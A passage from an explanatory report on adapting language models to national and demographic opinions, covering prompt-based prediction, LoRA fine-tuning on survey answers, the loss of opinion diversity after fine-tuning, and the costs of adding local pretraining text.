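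As in Tao and colleagues' study, countries whose values were far from the models' defaults gained most. Jordan had the largest gain from the prediction prompt in three of the models. Britain, Canada and the United States gained little, and Qwen got worse on all three. Models adjusted well on religion and poorly on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 failed to reproduce the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report and greatly overestimated trust in India. Wedgwood and colleagues think models handle large, familiar contrasts between countries better than details about their institutions. They take no position on whether a model should move closer to the survey.

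### Training on survey answers

Developers can make a more lasting change by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, used fine-tuning to target the people their models matched worst. They divided survey respondents in China, Slovakia and the United States into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education. They then asked three models to answer, as a member of each group, how important God is in their life.

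They fine-tuned two of the models, the Polish Bielik-11B and the Chinese Qwen3-4B. (Slovakia stood in for Poland, which was missing from the survey's seventh wave.) The method had three steps:

1. Find the five groups that the model matched worst. For Bielik all five were American, and for Qwen all five were Chinese.
2. Train the model on those groups' most common answers to about 200 or more other questions each, leaving out everything about religion.
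3. Ask all 63 groups about God again.

They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table shows the average change in distance from the human answers.

| Groups | Bielik, trained on American answers | Qwen, trained on Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|
| The five targets | 16.8% closer | 13.9% further |
| Other Chinese groups | 50.2% further | 27.6% further |
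| Slovak groups | 10.4% closer | 1.6% further |
| Other American groups | 6.3% further | 13.5% closer |

Training brought Bielik closer to its target groups but further from Chinese respondents. Afterwards, its five worst-matched groups were all Chinese, and four of them were aged 65 or over. The worst-matched group was 0.439 from the model on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the furthest American group before training had been 0.365 away. Neither model's average distance from the 58 untargeted groups changed significantly, so a developer who checked only that average would have missed the worse match with Chinese respondents.

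Czolgowski and Iyasele think Bielik learned cultural patterns that carried over from other subjects to religion, but the general upward shift they describe in its answers could produce these results by itself. Americans and Slovaks rate God's importance at 6.7 and 6.4 on average, while Chinese respondents rate it at 2.8, so higher answers for everyone would improve the match for the first two countries and worsen it for China. Qwen's answers also rose for the Chinese group that the researchers plot, even though it was trained on answers from China. With one question and three countries, it is hard to distinguish cultural learning from a general tendency to pick higher numbers.

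A separate set of extra parameters for each group would avoid some of this, because a correction for Americans would not change the Chinese answers. Czolgowski and Iyasele mention an earlier system, OpinionGPT, which had eleven such sets and let users choose among them. This makes the bias visible, but someone has to decide which groups get a set.

### How a closer match can flatten opinions

Fine-tuning can make a model match people better on average but lose the differences between them. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) measured both effects in *Aligned but Flattened*. They asked six open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters to answer 31 survey items as particular respondents from 14 countries, each described by traits such as region, age, education and marital status. They then fine-tuned the models on answers from other respondents in the same countries.

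They scored the similarity of two answers from 0 to 1, with partial credit for nearby answers when the options were ordered. *Alignment* was the average similarity between the model's answer and that of the respondent it was imitating. *Diversity* was the average of 1 − similarity between the model's answers for people from different countries. Both were scaled to run from 0 to 100.

Fine-tuning raised alignment in all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but it reduced diversity. Diversity was 37.9 among the human respondents. In the models, it fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning to below 11 afterwards. In one version of Gemma-2 it fell to 0.5, so the model gave almost the same answers whether it was imitating a Nigerian or a New Zealander. Leaving American and Australian respondents out of the training data didn't prevent the drop.

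Alignment can rise while diversity falls. Suppose that 60% of people answer yes to a question, 40% answer no, and nothing in their descriptions reveals which. A model that says yes 60% of the time will match a random respondent in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. A model that always says yes will match in 60%, a better score, even though it never gives the answer that 40% of people chose.

After fine-tuning, the models chose the most common human answer more often than before, and usually more often than people do. On average, people used 3.61 different options per question, while the models used between 2.06 and 2.66 before fine-tuning and between 1.06 and 1.71 afterwards.

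Following the majority doesn't explain every result. When asked about trust in people of another nationality, 53.8% of the human respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models always chose "do not trust very much". The researchers suggest that the models defaulted to a middle option close to most people's answers. But always choosing the majority answer, "trust somewhat", would have given a higher alignment score.

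Flattening is a serious problem if models are meant to adapt to their users. A model trained to sound Ethiopian could become better at giving the majority's answer and worse at representing the one person in eight who disagrees. The experiment covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Training on people's preferences between answers might have different effects. The Peking University team kept minority answers in its training data by writing examples in proportion to each option's share of survey responses, but the model may still not give those answers.

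### Changing the pretraining text instead

A developer could also raise the share of local text in pretraining, or continue pretraining an existing model on it. In principle, this has an advantage over training on survey answers, because the model would train on people's own arguments about marriage and religion, including arguments from people who disagree with the majority. The developer could also choose text by country instead of by language, for example by adding newspapers from Mexico but not from Spain.

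Changing the pretraining data takes far more compute than the other methods. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained Bielik on 1,180 short examples in under 14 minutes, using one graphics processor. If each example was about 150 tokens long, their three passes used roughly half a million tokens. Continued pretraining on 10 billion tokens, a modest amount, would use nearly 20,000 times as many. At the same speed, that would take about six months on the same processor, though a larger run would use the hardware more efficiently. Changing the mixture from the start means repeating all of pretraining.

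OpenAI argues for adapting existing models, noting that few countries can afford to build a leading one of their own. Its first pilot is a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. Tao and colleagues mention two national projects, a Swedish version of GPT from AI Sweden and a Japanese counterpart to ChatGPT that Japan's government has begun to develop.

Many languages also lack enough text. A model would have to train on the 770 million tokens of Swahili in the collection that Longpre and colleagues used 13 times to reach 10 billion, and repeated text gradually becomes less useful. In languages with plenty of text, some of it may be translated from English and still contain English speakers' opinions.

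There is little evidence that local text changes a model's values. AceGPT matched Egyptians slightly better than Llama-2-Chat did, but its different post-training could explain the gain. Before any fine-tuning, Bielik matched Slovaks somewhat better than Americans, but it matched Chinese respondents best, probably because more than half of them chose answer 1.

Wedgwood and colleagues tested three small models built for particular languages. When asked to predict answers from people in the matching countries, none improved as much as GPT-5.4 or Gemini:

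| Model | Language | Improvement | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais-2-8B | Arabic | −0.022 | 0.114 | 0.121 |
| YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | Russian | 0.010 | 0.081 | 0.064 |
| Airavata | Hindi | 0.031 | 0.093 | 0.108 |

The comparison isn't a fair test of local training, although the result looks bad for it. The local models are probably much smaller than the commercial ones. The score also measures improvement over each model's plain English answers, so a local model whose answers already resembled local opinion would have had little room to improve.

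Jinnai, cited by Czolgowski and Iyasele, found that a model fine-tuned on English text reflecting Japanese moral norms did better on Japanese commonsense morality than one fine-tuned on Japanese text reflecting Western norms. If the same is true of pretraining, a developer who wants a model to understand Japanese norms should consider the content of the added text before its language.
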